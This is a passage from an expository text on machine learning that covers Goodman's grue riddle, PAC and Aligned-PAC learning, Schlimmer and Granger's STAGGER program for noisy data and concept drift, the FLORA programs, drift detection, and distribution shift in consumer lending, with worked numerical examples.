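In the guarantor example one more kind of applicant would have settled which rule was right. The philosopher Nelson Goodman, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), described a case in which no example available to the learner could do so. The account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* runs as follows. A gemologist has examined many emeralds before some future time *t*, and all of them were green. This seems to support the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. Now define "grue" as applying to anything that is examined before *t* and green, or not examined before *t* and blue. Every emerald in the gemologist's notebook is also grue, so the same evidence fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue. But the two hypotheses disagree about an emerald that someone first examines after *t*. If it is grue, it is blue. (No emerald has to change colour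 for this to be so.)

Goodman called this the new riddle of induction. The old riddle, David Hume's, was what justifies us in expecting the future to resemble the past. Goodman argued that we have to say in which respects it should. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we readily infer that other pieces do too. But if one man in a room is a third son, we don't infer that the other men are. The two inferences have the same form, and so do the inferences to "green" and "grue".

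We cannot dismiss "grue" as artificial just because its definition mentions a date. Goodman showed this with a companion word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before *t* that are blue and to other things that are green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green", as examined before *t* and grue, or not examined before *t* and bleen. So we cannot tell from the form of a definition which words are fit for prediction, because the form depends on the words we started with.

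John Norton, a philosopher of science, objects that this symmetry holds only in contrived settings. It can hold in an imaginary world with almost no facts besides the emeralds' colours, or if we rewrite all of science in grue-like terms. Norton argues that in either case the two hypotheses would describe the same physical facts, or differ in a way that nobody could put into words, so we shouldn't expect induction to choose between them. In realistic settings, the other things we know about colour and light break the symmetry. That knowledge gives a gemologist good reason to prefer "green", but a program that has only a table of examples lacks it unless someone supplies it.

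Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. A predicate is well entrenched if people have often used it, or another predicate with the same extension, to make predictions. When two hypotheses conflict and have equally good records, we should project the one whose predicate is better entrenched. "Green" has a long history of such use, while "grue" has none. If neither predicate is better entrenched, we shouldn't project either hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this account describes how we in fact choose predicates and doesn't try to ultimately justify the choice.

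PAC learning neither solves Goodman's riddle nor conflicts with it. Suppose a lender's records end in 2026, and compare the rule "irregular work" with the rule "irregular work if the application came before 2027, and steady work if it came later". If the examples and the cases that count towards the error all come from before 2027, both rules can have zero error. If later cases count too, the sample must include some, but the lender has none yet. The theorem covers future applicants only if we assume that they come from the same distribution and are labelled by the same target concept, which is the assumption Goodman asked us to defend.

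The riddle is therefore about which concept the program learned as well as how often it will be wrong. An error is a disagreement with the target, so we can't count errors until we know what the target is. The lender's labels are correct under both rules. If we say that a program using the second rule has made a mistake, we rely on what the lender meant, which isn't in the data. Saul Kripke later raised a related puzzle about whether a person's past use of a word settles which rule they were following.

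In practice, a program's inductive bias determines which rule it learns. If the lender leaves the date of application out of the attributes, the program cannot represent the second rule. If the date is included, a preference for short rules will favour the first. But the lender chose the attributes, and the length of a rule depends on them. The simple network in the last section showed a mild form of this dependence when it treated debt differently according to whether the engineer had coded high debt or low debt as 1. The bias therefore picks out one concept, but whether it is the intended one depends on how well the attributes the designers chose match what they care about.

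Language models have a bias that looks like entrenchment, since they learn from text in which people often use "green" but hardly ever use "grue" outside philosophy. This probably makes them much less likely than an unrestricted learner to learn a bizarre rule. But it also favours the distinctions people have drawn most often, which may not be the ones designers want. For example, a system meant to recognise willing agreement might instead learn whichever test of consent earlier writers used most.

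### Many requirements in place of one

Designers could try to state their intention in many separate parts if a set of labels cannot express all of it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose Aligned-PAC learning, a version of PAC learning built on this idea.

Their main example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. On a wide road people drift a little to the left or right, and a model can raise its average score by predicting this drift more precisely. Hazards are rare, so a model that would hit half the obstacles it met would lose very little of its average score. A model with a better score could therefore be much more dangerous than one with a worse score. The example of the irregular workers with guarantors shows the same problem, with lower stakes.

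Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua replace the single average with a collection of requirements, which they call proxies. Each consists of a way of scoring errors, a distribution of cases on which to measure them, and a threshold that the average error must not exceed. One requirement might concern ordinary driving and another the probability of a collision in hazardous situations, however rare those are on real roads. The aim is to minimise the probability that the model violates a requirement picked at random from the collection. Once a model meets a requirement, doing better on it does not reduce this probability, so skill on wide roads cannot make up for hitting obstacles. Ordinary PAC learning is the special case with one requirement and no threshold.

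The designers train on some of the requirements and want to know whether success extends to the others. The paper's simplest result is a test for a finished model. The designers draw new requirements at random, draw new cases for each, and accept the model only if it passes every time. If all errors and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, 120 requirements with 35 cases each, or 4,200 cases in all, are enough to be confident that the model misses no more than 5 per cent of requirements by more than 0.1. A model that falls short of this standard has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing. The reasoning resembles the proof for finite hypothesis spaces. For such a model, each draw has more than a 5 per cent chance of picking a requirement that it misses by more than 0.1, and 35 cases are enough to detect a miss of that size at least half the time. The model therefore fails each round with a probability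 of more than 2.5 per cent and is unlikely to pass all 120. The test works for any model, including a large neural network, because it makes no assumption about the hypothesis space, but it can reject a good model that only just meets some of its thresholds.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also show how to estimate the gap between a model's performance on its training requirements and on the whole collection. To estimate the gap to within ε, the designers need on the order of 1/ε² new requirements and on the order of 1/ε² cases. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can do better in general, apart from a constant factor.

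A further theorem covers a program that repeatedly trains a model and then gives more weight to the requirements that the model violates. After training, the program picks one of the models at random each time it has to act. This mixture meets all the training requirements on average under two assumptions. The first is that a single rule in the hypothesis space meets practically every requirement by some margin. The second is that the training procedure finds a rule close to the best available for any weighting of the requirements. Both assumptions are strong. The theorem can also require many rounds of training, about 24,000 for 100 requirements and a margin of 0.1, and each round trains a model. Fewer rounds may be enough in practice, but the paper contains only proofs and no experiments.

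The authors leave open how many training requirements a learner needs before success on them carries over to requirements it hasn't seen. They have an easy answer for finite hypothesis spaces when the program knows its exact average error on each requirement, but none for the models people use in practice. They also leave open how to choose a collection of requirements that represents what the designers want. A long list of near-duplicates could miss something important. An AI system could write requirements, but it might overlook the same things as the model under test.

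The second question seems harder to me, because all the guarantees are relative to the collection of requirements. A lender who writes a requirement about irregular workers with guarantors has solved the earlier problem, but only because the lender thought of it. If nobody thinks of that requirement, no number of random draws will produce it. The guarantee is again an average, now over requirements, so a model can pass the test and still violate a few of them completely.

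For consent, the designers might require the system to correctly classify cases where someone said yes only after refusing several times. To write that requirement, they have to decide whether such cases count as consent, a decision they had avoided by using a majority vote among annotators. Another team could decide differently, and each team's model could pass its own test.

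## How did early programs cope with noisy examples and changing concepts?

PAC learning assumes that a single target concept determines every label, past and future. A program that learns from cases as they arrive may meet wrong labels, and the concept itself may change. After a failed prediction, the program has to decide whether the case was noise or the concept has begun to drift. Suppose it has learned that a low barometer means rain, and a day with a low barometer stays dry. If the barometer was faulty or the day was an ordinary exception, the program should keep its rule. But if a volcano has recently erupted and altered the weather, the dry day may be the first sign that the rule no longer works. Schlimmer and Granger set out this problem in *Beyond incremental processing*, a 1986 conference paper, and tried to solve it with a program called STAGGER, which they describe at greater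 length in *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*.

The version-space method could not distinguish noise from a change in the concept. Its two bounds only move towards each other, so a wrong label and a changed concept both eliminate rules, and may leave none. Mitchell and two colleagues had proposed a modification that could tolerate a little noise or learn rules containing "or", but not both. Schlimmer and Granger doubted that anyone could alter the method to let a bound move back when the concept changed.

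Quinlan had shown that ID3 tolerated random errors in both labels and attributes, but it builds its tree from all the examples at once. If the concept changes halfway through, the earlier and later examples contradict each other, and ID3 doesn't give the later ones more weight. Schlimmer and Granger suggested keeping a queue of cases, testing the tree on them as each new one arrived, and building a new tree whenever it misclassified too many. They thought that this would take too much storage and computing time.

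### Four counts and two weights

STAGGER represents a concept as a set of descriptions, each with two weights. A description is a Boolean combination of attribute values, joined with "and", "or" and "not". At first the set contains only single values, so if objects can be small, medium or large; red, blue or green; and circular, square or triangular, it starts with nine descriptions. Every description influences every prediction, whereas Winston's program uses a single model.

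The program keeps four counts for each description and updates them after every case. The terms "confirming" and "infirming" come from Bruner, Goodnow and Austin.

| | Description matches the instance | Description does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Positive instance | Confirming, *C*ₚ | Infirming, *I*ₚ |
| Negative instance | Infirming, *I*ₙ | Confirming, *C*ₙ |

The program calculates two weights from these counts. Logical sufficiency compares how often the description matches positive instances with how often it matches negative ones:

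LS = [*C*ₚ / (*C*ₚ + *I*ₚ)] ÷ [*I*ₙ / (*I*ₙ + *C*ₙ)].

Logical necessity makes the same comparison for instances that the description does not match:

LN = [*I*ₚ / (*C*ₚ + *I*ₚ)] ÷ [*C*ₙ / (*I*ₙ + *C*ₙ)].

If a description is unrelated to the concept, both weights are 1. If it is evidence for the concept, LS is above 1 and LN is below 1. The two weights are needed because a description can be necessary without being sufficient. For example, every father is male, so the description "male" matches every positive instance of the concept "father", and its *I*ₚ and LN are both zero. Examples of men without children reduce its LS but leave both of these at zero.

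Schlimmer and Granger took both measures from Prospector, an expert system for mineral exploration. Duda, Hart and Nilsson (1976) explained in *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems* that such systems relied on expert judgement because adequate statistical samples were lacking. STAGGER instead has a stream of labelled cases, so it can estimate its weights by counting.

To classify a new instance, the program starts with the prior odds, the number of positive instances so far divided by the number of negative ones. It multiplies them by the LS of every description that matches the instance and the LN of every description that doesn't:

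odds(positive) = prior odds × (LS of each match) × (LN of each non-match).

If the result is above 1, it predicts a positive instance, and if it is below 1, a negative one.

### A windy day

Schlimmer and Granger work through an example with fourteen days that Quinlan had used, each with an outlook, a temperature, a humidity and a note of whether it was windy. The labels are simply "positive" and "negative". The program starts every count at 10, which prevents the first few cases from producing extreme weights, and lets a count decay to 99 per cent of its value after increasing it. After a few days it meets a rainy, cool and windy day with normal humidity. At that point the description "normal humidity" has matched positive days with a count of 14.19 out of 25.83 and negative days with a count of 10.78 out of 24.29, so its LS is 0.549 ÷ 0.444, or 1.24. The program uses one weight from each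 of its ten descriptions:

| Description | Matches the day? | Weight used |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook rain | Yes | LS = 1.00 |
| Temperature cool | Yes | LS = 0.99 |
| Humidity normal | Yes | LS = 1.24 |
| Windy | Yes | LS = 0.83 |
| Outlook sunny | No | LN = 1.31 |
| Outlook overcast | No | LN = 0.87 |
| Temperature mild | No | LN = 0.92 |
| Temperature hot | No | LN = 1.19 |
| Humidity high | No | LN = 1.24 |
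| Not windy | No | LN = 0.83 |

The four LS weights multiply to 1.02 and the six LN weights to 1.28. With prior odds of 1.09, the odds that the day is positive are 1.09 × 1.02 × 1.28 = 1.42, a probability of about 59 per cent.

This probability is unreliable because multiplying the weights is justified only if the descriptions are independent within each class, and here they aren't. A day with normal humidity cannot also have high humidity, yet the program multiplies by 1.24 because humidity is normal and by 1.24 again because it is not high. If the program counted each attribute once, using only the value the day has, the odds would be 1.09 × 1.02, or about 1.11 to 1, and it would make the same prediction with hardly any confidence.

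The day was in fact negative, so the program first updates its counts. The four descriptions that matched have now matched one more negative instance, so their *I*ₙ goes up by one. The other six correctly did not match, so their *C*ₙ goes up by one. The counts for positive instances do not change. Ignoring the slight decay, the LS of "normal humidity" falls from 1.24 to about 1.18. The LS of "overcast" rises from 1.19 to about 1.24, although the day was not overcast, because overcast days are now a smaller share of the negative days.

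### How the program proposes and drops rules

STAGGER cannot learn every concept by changing weights alone. If its descriptions use only single values, it has the same limits as a neural network with no layers between input and output, and cannot represent "irregular work or high debt but not both". It therefore also builds new descriptions, but only after a mistake, and the kind of mistake determines what it builds.

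A false positive suggests that the program is being too general, so it proposes a conjunction. It looks for two conditions that are probably both necessary, one that the instance met and one that it failed to meet. For each it picks the description with the lowest LN. On the windy day, the lowest LN among the matching descriptions belonged to "normal humidity" (0.81) and the lowest among the others to "not windy" (0.83). The new rule is therefore "normal humidity and not windy". (At this step the paper gives "lowest LS" for the second condition, which would have selected "sunny". Its general account of the method and the rule it reports both require LN.)

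A false negative suggests that the program is too specific, so the program proposes a disjunction, a rule that joins two conditions with "or". It picks descriptions with a high LS because each condition in a disjunction should be sufficient on its own. After either kind of mistake, it also proposes the negation of a description that has done badly. On the windy day it negated "windy", but the set already contained "not windy", so it removed "windy" at once.

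STAGGER keeps a new description only if it performs better than the parts it was built from. For "normal humidity and not windy", the threshold is 0.81, the lower LN of the two parts. If the conjunction's LN falls below that, the program adopts it and removes the parts from the active set. If the conjunction's weights stop changing before its LN falls below the threshold, the program discards it. These rules limit the set to at most two descriptions per attribute value, so STAGGER never has to store the cases themselves.

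STAGGER also saves the parts it has removed. If an adopted rule later falls back past its threshold, the program reactivates those parts and lets them compete with the rule again. This backtracking allows STAGGER to abandon a rule that used to work.

On the weather data, STAGGER eventually formed the rule "normal humidity and not windy, or overcast". This rule classifies twelve of the fourteen days correctly but misses two positive days, one sunny and windy and the other rainy with high humidity. STAGGER gets these two right only because its other descriptions also influence the prediction. It could learn from all fourteen days, so this success doesn't show how well it would predict new weather.

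### The link to animal conditioning

Schlimmer and Granger chose their weights partly because animals seem to evaluate evidence in a similar way. In *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, Rescorla (1968) trained 24 rats to press a lever for food, then removed the lever, played them two-minute tones (the conditioned stimulus, or CS) and gave them electric shocks. One group received shocks at random moments, whether or not the tone was on. A second group had the same schedule with the shocks outside the tone removed, so both groups received, on average, the same number of shocks during the tone.

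When the lever was back, rats in the second group pressed it far less often during the tone, a sign of fear. The tone had little effect on the first group, for whom it carried no information about when a shock would come. A third group, which received as few shocks as the second but at random times, did not learn to fear the tone either. So fear depended on contingency, the difference between the probability of a shock with the tone and without it. The number of times tone and shock had occurred together could not explain the result.

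In a second experiment, with 80 rats, Rescorla varied the two probabilities. We can calculate the weights STAGGER would give the tone as a predictor of shock by treating each two-minute stretch as an instance. A session had twelve stretches with the tone and time for 48 without it. For the groups with a 0.4 probability of shock during the tone, the expected counts give these values:

| Probability of shock without the tone | LS of the tone | LN of the tone |
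|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

The rats' fear followed the same order. It was strongest in the group that received shocks only with the tone, and there was little or none when shocks were equally likely with and without it. This agreement follows partly from algebra, since LS is above 1 exactly when a shock is more likely with the tone than without it.

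Schlimmer and Granger drew a stronger conclusion, that an animal fails to learn if the two events occur apart "even a small number of times". But Rescorla found a more gradual effect. Rats with a 0.2 probability of shock outside the tone still learned to fear the tone, though less than rats with a probability of 0.1. STAGGER's weights also change gradually, so its formulas fit the experiment better than their summary does.

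### One-sided and two-sided noise

The contingency result led Schlimmer and Granger to distinguish random noise from systematic noise. Random noise causes errors in both directions, as when a thermometer sometimes reads too high and sometimes too low. Systematic noise causes errors in only one direction, even though nobody can predict when the next one will occur. For example, a leaky rain gauge may read too low but never too high, and a smoke detector may give false alarms but never miss a fire. Systematic noise adds to only one of the counts *I*ₚ and *I*ₙ, while random noise adds to both.

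Suppose that 100 borrowers with irregular work all default and 100 with steady work all repay, and that a clerk then makes mistakes in recording the outcomes. The description "irregular work" gets these weights:

| Errors in the records | LS | LN |
|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | 0 |
| 25 repaid loans recorded as defaults | Infinite | 0.20 |
| 25 defaults recorded as repaid | 5 | 0 |
| 25 errors, split evenly between the two kinds | 7 | 0.14 |
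| 50 errors, split evenly between the two kinds | 3 | 0.33 |

When all the errors are in the same direction, one of the weights stays at its extreme value, so irregular work still counts as a perfect indicator. When the errors are in both directions, both weights move towards 1, the value for an irrelevant description.

In their noise experiment, Schlimmer and Granger trained STAGGER on a simple conjunction with increasing amounts of error. With one-sided noise, it still formed an accurate description when every positive example had a random label, because the negative examples remained reliable. With two-sided noise, its accuracy fell sharply. However, the two-sided runs contained more wrong labels at the same nominal noise level because errors could affect both classes, so part of the difference may come from the amount of noise rather than its direction.

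Learning is still possible with two-sided noise. In *Learning from Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1987) gave an efficient algorithm for a class of rules that includes all conjunctions, and proved that it works as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Under that condition, the true rule agrees with more of the labels than any rival in the long run, so a learner with enough examples can find it. STAGGER lost accuracy because of how it weighs evidence and how many cases it had.

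Tolerating one-sided errors can also lead to false positives. If a feature is present in every positive instance and in many negative ones, its LN stays low, and the program may keep predicting positives whenever the feature is present. Schlimmer and Granger acknowledged this and pointed out that animals make similar mistakes.

The method also depends on the errors being scattered. If the clerk wrongly records a default for every borrower who has moved house, and the form includes a question about moving, the counts will support "moved house" as a predictor and STAGGER will learn the clerk's mistake as part of the concept. One-sided noise in Schlimmer and Granger's sense therefore differs from a consistent gap between the labelled concept and the intended one, which the program cannot detect.

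### Noise or change?

STAGGER distinguishes noise from change by the weight it uses to judge each rule. It judges a conjunction by its LN. Suppose it has adopted the rule that borrowers with irregular work and high debt default. If some of these borrowers repay, *I*ₙ goes up, but the rule's LN barely changes and the program keeps the rule. If borrowers with steady work start to default, *I*ₚ goes up and the LN rises, and the program backtracks once the LN passes the threshold. It judges a disjunction by its LS, so the opposite kind of failure triggers backtracking. In effect, the program treats more errors of an expected kind as noise, and errors of a new kind as evidence that the concept has changed.

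STAGGER can distinguish noise from a changed concept only if the two produce different errors. If a clerk starts wrongly recording defaults for steady workers who have repaid, those records add to the same count as a real wave of defaults among steady workers would. STAGGER would revise its rule in both cases, and no program could tell them apart from the same records at that point. If the clerk stops making mistakes, later labels will move STAGGER back towards its old rule, but it will have made wrong predictions in the meantime.

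In the conference paper, Schlimmer and Granger tested whether STAGGER would mistake noise for change. After the program had learned a concept defined by colour and shape, they gave a quarter of the positive instances random labels, which would make about one in eight of them wrong. Its performance did not suffer. But the only errors were positive instances labelled negative. The published experiments also tested noise and change separately, so they don't show how the program copes with both at once.

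### Three definitions of one concept

In their main experiment on change, Schlimmer and Granger gave STAGGER labelled objects and changed the definition of the concept twice without warning. At first an object was positive if it was small and red, then if it was green or circular, and finally if it was medium or large. A program that kept the first rule after the first change would mislabel sixteen of the 27 possible combinations of three sizes, three colours and three shapes.

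Accuracy dropped immediately after each change and then recovered. In all three phases the program formed the exact definition and ranked it above every other description. The number of descriptions it was considering rose sharply after each change, as backtracking restored earlier ones, and fell again as the program settled on a new rule.

Schlimmer and Granger then repeated the experiment with more than four times as much training on each definition, and the program took considerably longer to recover. This is because new misses change the error rate less when the counts are already large. Suppose a description has matched ten positive instances and missed one. If it misses the next ten, the share of positives it misses rises from 9 per cent to 52 per cent. If it had started with fifty matches and five misses, the same ten misses would raise the share only to 23 per cent. The decay in the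 counts reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

The longer a rule has worked, the longer STAGGER goes on applying it after it has failed. Its designers regarded this delay as a merit, because animals with long training are also slow to give up what they have learned, and a rule with a long record of success deserves more trust. That is reasonable if a long record is a sign that changes are rare, but a lender whose rule has worked for ten years has no assurance that the next recession will be mild. Later methods deliberately forget old cases to adapt faster.

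A program that tracks change also has to be sensitive to the order of its examples. Young, Plotkin and Linz had counted this sensitivity as a weakness in Winston's program, but Schlimmer and Granger defended it with the example of a fox hunting rabbits. If all the white rabbits come first and all the brown ones later, the season has probably changed, and the fox should now look for brown. If white and brown rabbits appear together, it should look for either. The rabbits may be the same in both cases, so a learner that ignored their order would give the same answer.

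### Using one concept to learn another

Schlimmer and Granger's last experiment used a chess endgame that Quinlan had studied, in which Black has a king and a knight and White has a king and a rook. The rook pins the knight, which cannot move without exposing its king to check. The concept to learn is "safe", meaning that Black can move the king to defend the knight, so that White cannot capture the knight without losing the rook. Sixteen attributes describe the position, including the distances between pieces and whether a piece is at the edge of the board. Many boards share the same attribute values, so the 95,480 possible boards have only 3,259 different descriptions.

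Quinlan had also supplied a more abstract attribute, whether the black king can move next to the knight. With this attribute STAGGER learned the short rule that the knight is safe if the black king can move next to it and the white king is not already beside it. The supplied attribute had made the rule much easier to learn, so Schlimmer and Granger removed it and trained the program to recognise those positions as a separate concept, using only the sixteen simpler attributes. The rule it learned was correct for more than 99 per cent of the 3,259 descriptions. STAGGER then added its answer for each board as a new attribute and used it to learn the same short rule for "safe".

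The experiment is a small example of the teaching Valiant had recommended, in which a learner builds complicated concepts from simpler ones. It also relied heavily on the teachers, who chose the intermediate concept, labelled boards for it, and presented it first. If the examples of the two concepts had been mixed, learning one would not have helped with the other. Any mistakes in the first concept also become wrong attribute values for the second.

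### What STAGGER took as given

STAGGER could combine attributes but could not invent the basic ones. It also could not represent a relation such as "two objects of the same colour", so it could not learn Winston's arches. Schlimmer (1987), in *Learning and Representation Change*, extended the program to numerical attributes by letting it choose where to divide a range. It could then learn "red and between 5 and 15 in size" by finding the two dividing points itself. It still could not learn "red or between 5 and 15 in size, but not both", because for that concept size alone does not indicate where to divide the range.

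STAGGER also took the labels as given. In the experiments on change, the researchers kept the same objects but changed the rule for labelling them. A lender makes a similar change when it starts counting a loan as in default after sixty days without payment instead of ninety. STAGGER would respond to this as it would to a change in how borrowers behave, because in both cases its only evidence would be different labels for similar applicants.

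Labels for consent could mislead the program even if every annotator were careful and consistent. Suppose some annotators require an explicit "yes", while others look for willing behaviour and reject a "yes" given under pressure. The second group would add to both infirming counts for the description "said yes", because they label some willing people who never said yes as positive and some people who said yes under pressure as negative. As with two-sided noise, STAGGER would move the weights of "said yes" towards 1, as though the word had little bearing on consent, when the annotators were applying two different norms.

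Finally, STAGGER needed the correct answer soon after each prediction. In the experiments, the label arrived before the next case, so the program could begin to revise its rule after its first mistake. A lender that waits two years to learn who defaulted would update the program's counts with two-year-old applications. If the concept changed today, every label that arrived over the next two years would still reflect the old concept.

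## What happens when a concept changes after a model has learned it?

STAGGER could detect a change only from a run of wrong predictions. But predictions can start to go wrong for several reasons, and a lender should respond differently to each.

The mix of applicants may change. If the lender opens a branch in a port where most work is casual, it will see more irregular workers, but they may default as often as irregular workers always have. Similar people may also apply but behave differently, as when steady workers lose their jobs in a recession and more of them default. Or the lender may redefine the category, as in the earlier example of a switch from ninety days without payment to sixty.

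Let *X* be an applicant's attributes, *Y* the label, and *P*ₜ the probabilities at time *t*. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, define a temporal shift as any difference in *P*ₜ(*X*, *Y*) between two times. This joint probability is a product:

*P*ₜ(*X*, *Y*) = *P*ₜ(*X*) × *P*ₜ(*Y* | *X*).

The port branch changes *P*(*X*), the mix of applicants. The recession changes *P*(*Y* | *X*), the probability of the label given the attributes, which is called concept drift. The sixty-day rule also changes *P*(*Y* | *X*), but only because *Y* now records a different event. Narasimhamurthy and Kuncheva (2007) found that some researchers use "concept" for the category of interest and others for the whole distribution, so they avoided the word in *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments*.

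Only the sixty-day rule changes what "default" means. A borrower who falls seventy days behind and then catches up has defaulted under the sixty-day rule but not under the ninety-day rule, even though he paid on the same dates. A recession may produce more borrowers like him, but a clerk with the old rulebook would still label every loan correctly during the recession, or after the port branch opens.

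The error rate doesn't reveal which of these changes has happened. Suppose that the model predicts default for irregular workers and repayment for steady ones, and that 1,000 people borrow each year:

| | Steady workers who default | Irregular workers who default | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 80 of 800 | 120 of 200 | 160 |
| More irregular workers apply | 60 of 600 | 240 of 400 | 220 |
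| Recession | 150 of 800 | 130 of 200 | 220 |
| Sixty-day rule | 150 of 800 | 130 of 200 | 220 |

The error rate rises from 16 to 22 per cent in each case. The lender can recognise the change in applicants by working out the default rate for each group, because those rates are still 10 and 60 per cent. But the recession and the sixty-day rule produce identical figures. To tell them apart, the lender has to go back to the payment records and count defaults under the ninety-day rule. It can also use those records to relabel all its old loans under the new rule immediately, but it can't use loans made in good years to learn how people will behave in a recession.

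Concept drift can lower the error rate. If 160 rather than 120 of the 200 irregular workers defaulted, the number of wrong predictions would fall from 160 to 120.

### The same score, a different risk

Sometimes *P*(*Y* | *X*) changes because applicants have changed in a way that the lender's recorded attributes don't capture. Credit scores during the pandemic are an example. *The Effects of Credit Score Migration on Subprime Auto Loan and Credit Card Delinquencies* (Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues, 2024) describes how income support and permission to postpone payments brought late payments to near-record lows. Many people's scores rose. *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise in Credit Card Delinquency* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2023) found suggestive evidence that these people were financially different from those whose scores had improved in earlier years. For a lender that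 saw only the score, the same score would have indicated a different risk than before.

It can be hard to tell which change has occurred, even with a lot of data. *Credit card delinquencies are higher than in 2019 because lenders took on more risk* (2024), a post by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, reported that 8 per cent of cards opened in 2021 had become delinquent after just over two years, while cards opened in 2016 took about four years to reach that rate. Delinquencies had not risen similarly among cards opened in earlier years. This supports the post's explanation, because a general change in behaviour should have affected old customers too.

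Stavins (2025) checked this against records from large US banks in *Are Recently Issued Credit Card Accounts More Risky?* Just over 4 per cent of accounts opened in 2019 were delinquent a year later, compared with under 3 per cent of those opened in 2020 and nearly 6 per cent of those opened in 2022. The scores of the riskier new customers did fall in 2021 and 2022. But scores were recovering through 2023, and cards opened that year were also unusually likely to be delinquent a year later, so lower scores may not fully explain the increase.

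### A window of recent cases

In *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, Widmer and Kubat (1996) use "hidden context" to mean an unrecorded influence that can change a concept. One of their examples is the season, which can change the rules for predicting the weather. They wrote a family of programs, FLORA, that deliberately forget old cases.

FLORA keeps a window of recent labelled cases and sorts its descriptions, which are conjunctions of attribute values, into three sets. Descriptions in the first set match only positive cases in the window, and FLORA uses them to make predictions. Those in the second match only negative cases, and those in the third match both.

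Suppose "irregular work" matches twelve defaulters in the window and nobody who repaid. Then the government starts guaranteeing casual workers' wages, and an irregular worker repays. FLORA moves "irregular work" to the mixed set and stops using it to predict default. More irregular workers repay, and once the twelve defaulters have dropped out of the window, the description matches only people who repaid, so FLORA moves it to the negative set. If the first repayment was instead a fluke, the description returns to the positive set once that case has left the window.

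FLORA2 adjusts the size of the window after every case. It discards the oldest 20 per cent of cases if its recent accuracy is below 70 per cent and falling, or if its positive descriptions have become too long for the number of cases they cover. Three such cuts in a row reduce a window of 40 cases to just over 20. When the descriptions look stable, the program drops one old case for each new one, or two if they look extremely stable. Otherwise it drops nothing and the window grows.

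Widmer and Kubat tested FLORA2 on the three definitions that Schlimmer and Granger had used for STAGGER, with 40 training cases for each. Accuracy fell sharply at each change and soon approached 100 per cent again. The window usually grew a little before it shrank, because the program reacted only after several errors. FLORA2 also adapted when the new definition replaced the old one gradually, over as many as 200 cases, although its accuracy stayed low for longer.

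FLORA3 also saves its descriptions when they are stable, so that it can reuse them when a context such as a season or a recession returns. When it detects a possible change, it finds the saved description that best fits the window, adjusts it to the cases there, and adopts the result if it is shorter than the current description. Widmer and Kubat repeated the three definitions in a cycle, and from the second round FLORA3 almost always recovered faster than FLORA2. In the first round it did worse on the third definition, because it sometimes brought back an old description that didn't apply.

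Wrong labels easily disrupted both programs, because one contrary case was enough to remove a good description from the positive set. FLORA4 keeps a description as long as its predictive accuracy is higher than the overall share of positive cases at the 80 per cent confidence level. It therefore reacts more slowly to the first signs of a change, but it recovers sooner than FLORA3 because a few leftover cases from the old context no longer block a good new description. When a fifth of the training cases had random labels, so that about a tenth of all the labels were wrong, FLORA4 soon came close to the best accuracy that the noise allowed.

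### An alarm for rising errors

*Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) presents a method for detecting change that works with any learner. PAC theory implies that a learner's error rate should fall as it sees more examples, as long as the distribution stays the same, so a significant rise suggests that the distribution has changed.

After *i* cases, the program calculates *p*, the share of its predictions that have been wrong, and the standard deviation of that share:

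*s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*i*).

The method stores the values of *p* and *s* when their sum is lowest, as *p*ₘᵢₙ and *s*ₘᵢₙ. It gives a warning when *p* + *s* reaches *p*ₘᵢₙ + 2*s*ₘᵢₙ and signals drift when the sum reaches *p*ₘᵢₙ + 3*s*ₘᵢₙ.

Suppose that a lender's model has misclassified 90 of its first 900 borrowers, and that *p* + *s* is at its lowest value so far. Then *p* = 0.10 and *s* = √(0.10 × 0.90/900) = 0.01, so *p* + *s* = 0.11. The program will warn if the sum reaches 0.12 and declare drift if it reaches 0.13.

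If the model starts getting 30 per cent of cases wrong, the program will issue a warning after about 47 more borrowers and declare a change after about 99. It then discards every case from before the warning and trains a new model on the fifty or so that followed. If the error rate falls again before it reaches the higher threshold, the program treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the old model.

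Because *p* is an average over the whole record, old successes dilute new errors, as they did in STAGGER. After 9,000 cases at the same 10 per cent error rate, the jump to 30 per cent would take about 290 cases to detect instead of 99. The alarm can also miss a small but permanent change. If the error rate rose from 10 to 12 per cent after the first 900 cases, *p* would rise slowly towards 0.12 while *s* shrank. On average, their sum would trigger a late warning but never reach the 0.13 needed for an alarm.

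Gama and colleagues tested the alarm with three learners on eight artificial datasets. On the STAGGER definitions, a neural network finished with an error rate of 35.1 per cent without the alarm and 0.2 per cent with it. A perceptron, a network with a single layer, improved much less, and on three of the datasets it did slightly worse with the alarm.

They also used real prices from an Australian electricity market, where nobody knew whether or when the concept had changed. A decision tree trained on the whole record misclassified 18.7 per cent of the last day's data. The alarm led the program to train on only about the last eighty days, and the error rate fell to 10.4 per cent. That equalled the best result the researchers could get by choosing the starting date in hindsight.

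The alarm still does not identify why errors have risen. When the port branch opened, the alarm would have discarded years of records that were still accurate for both groups of workers.

### Forgetting too fast or too slowly

Suppose a lender receives labels for 100 irregular workers a month, and their default rate jumps from 10 to 20 per cent. If the lender estimates the rate from only the latest month's labels, the estimate will reflect the new rate straight away, but with a standard error of four percentage points. It could easily be 16 per cent one month and 24 the next. If the lender uses the last 10,000 labels, the standard error is about 0.3 points in stable times. But that window covers more than eight years, and a year after the jump the estimate will have risen only to about 11 per cent.

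The best window depends on how often the concept changes, which the lender doesn't know. Widmer and Kubat cite theoretical work by David Helmbold and Philip Long on a concept that shifts slightly with every case. If the learner's error is to stay below ε, their algorithm tolerates a shift per case proportional to

ε² / (*d* ln(1/ε)),

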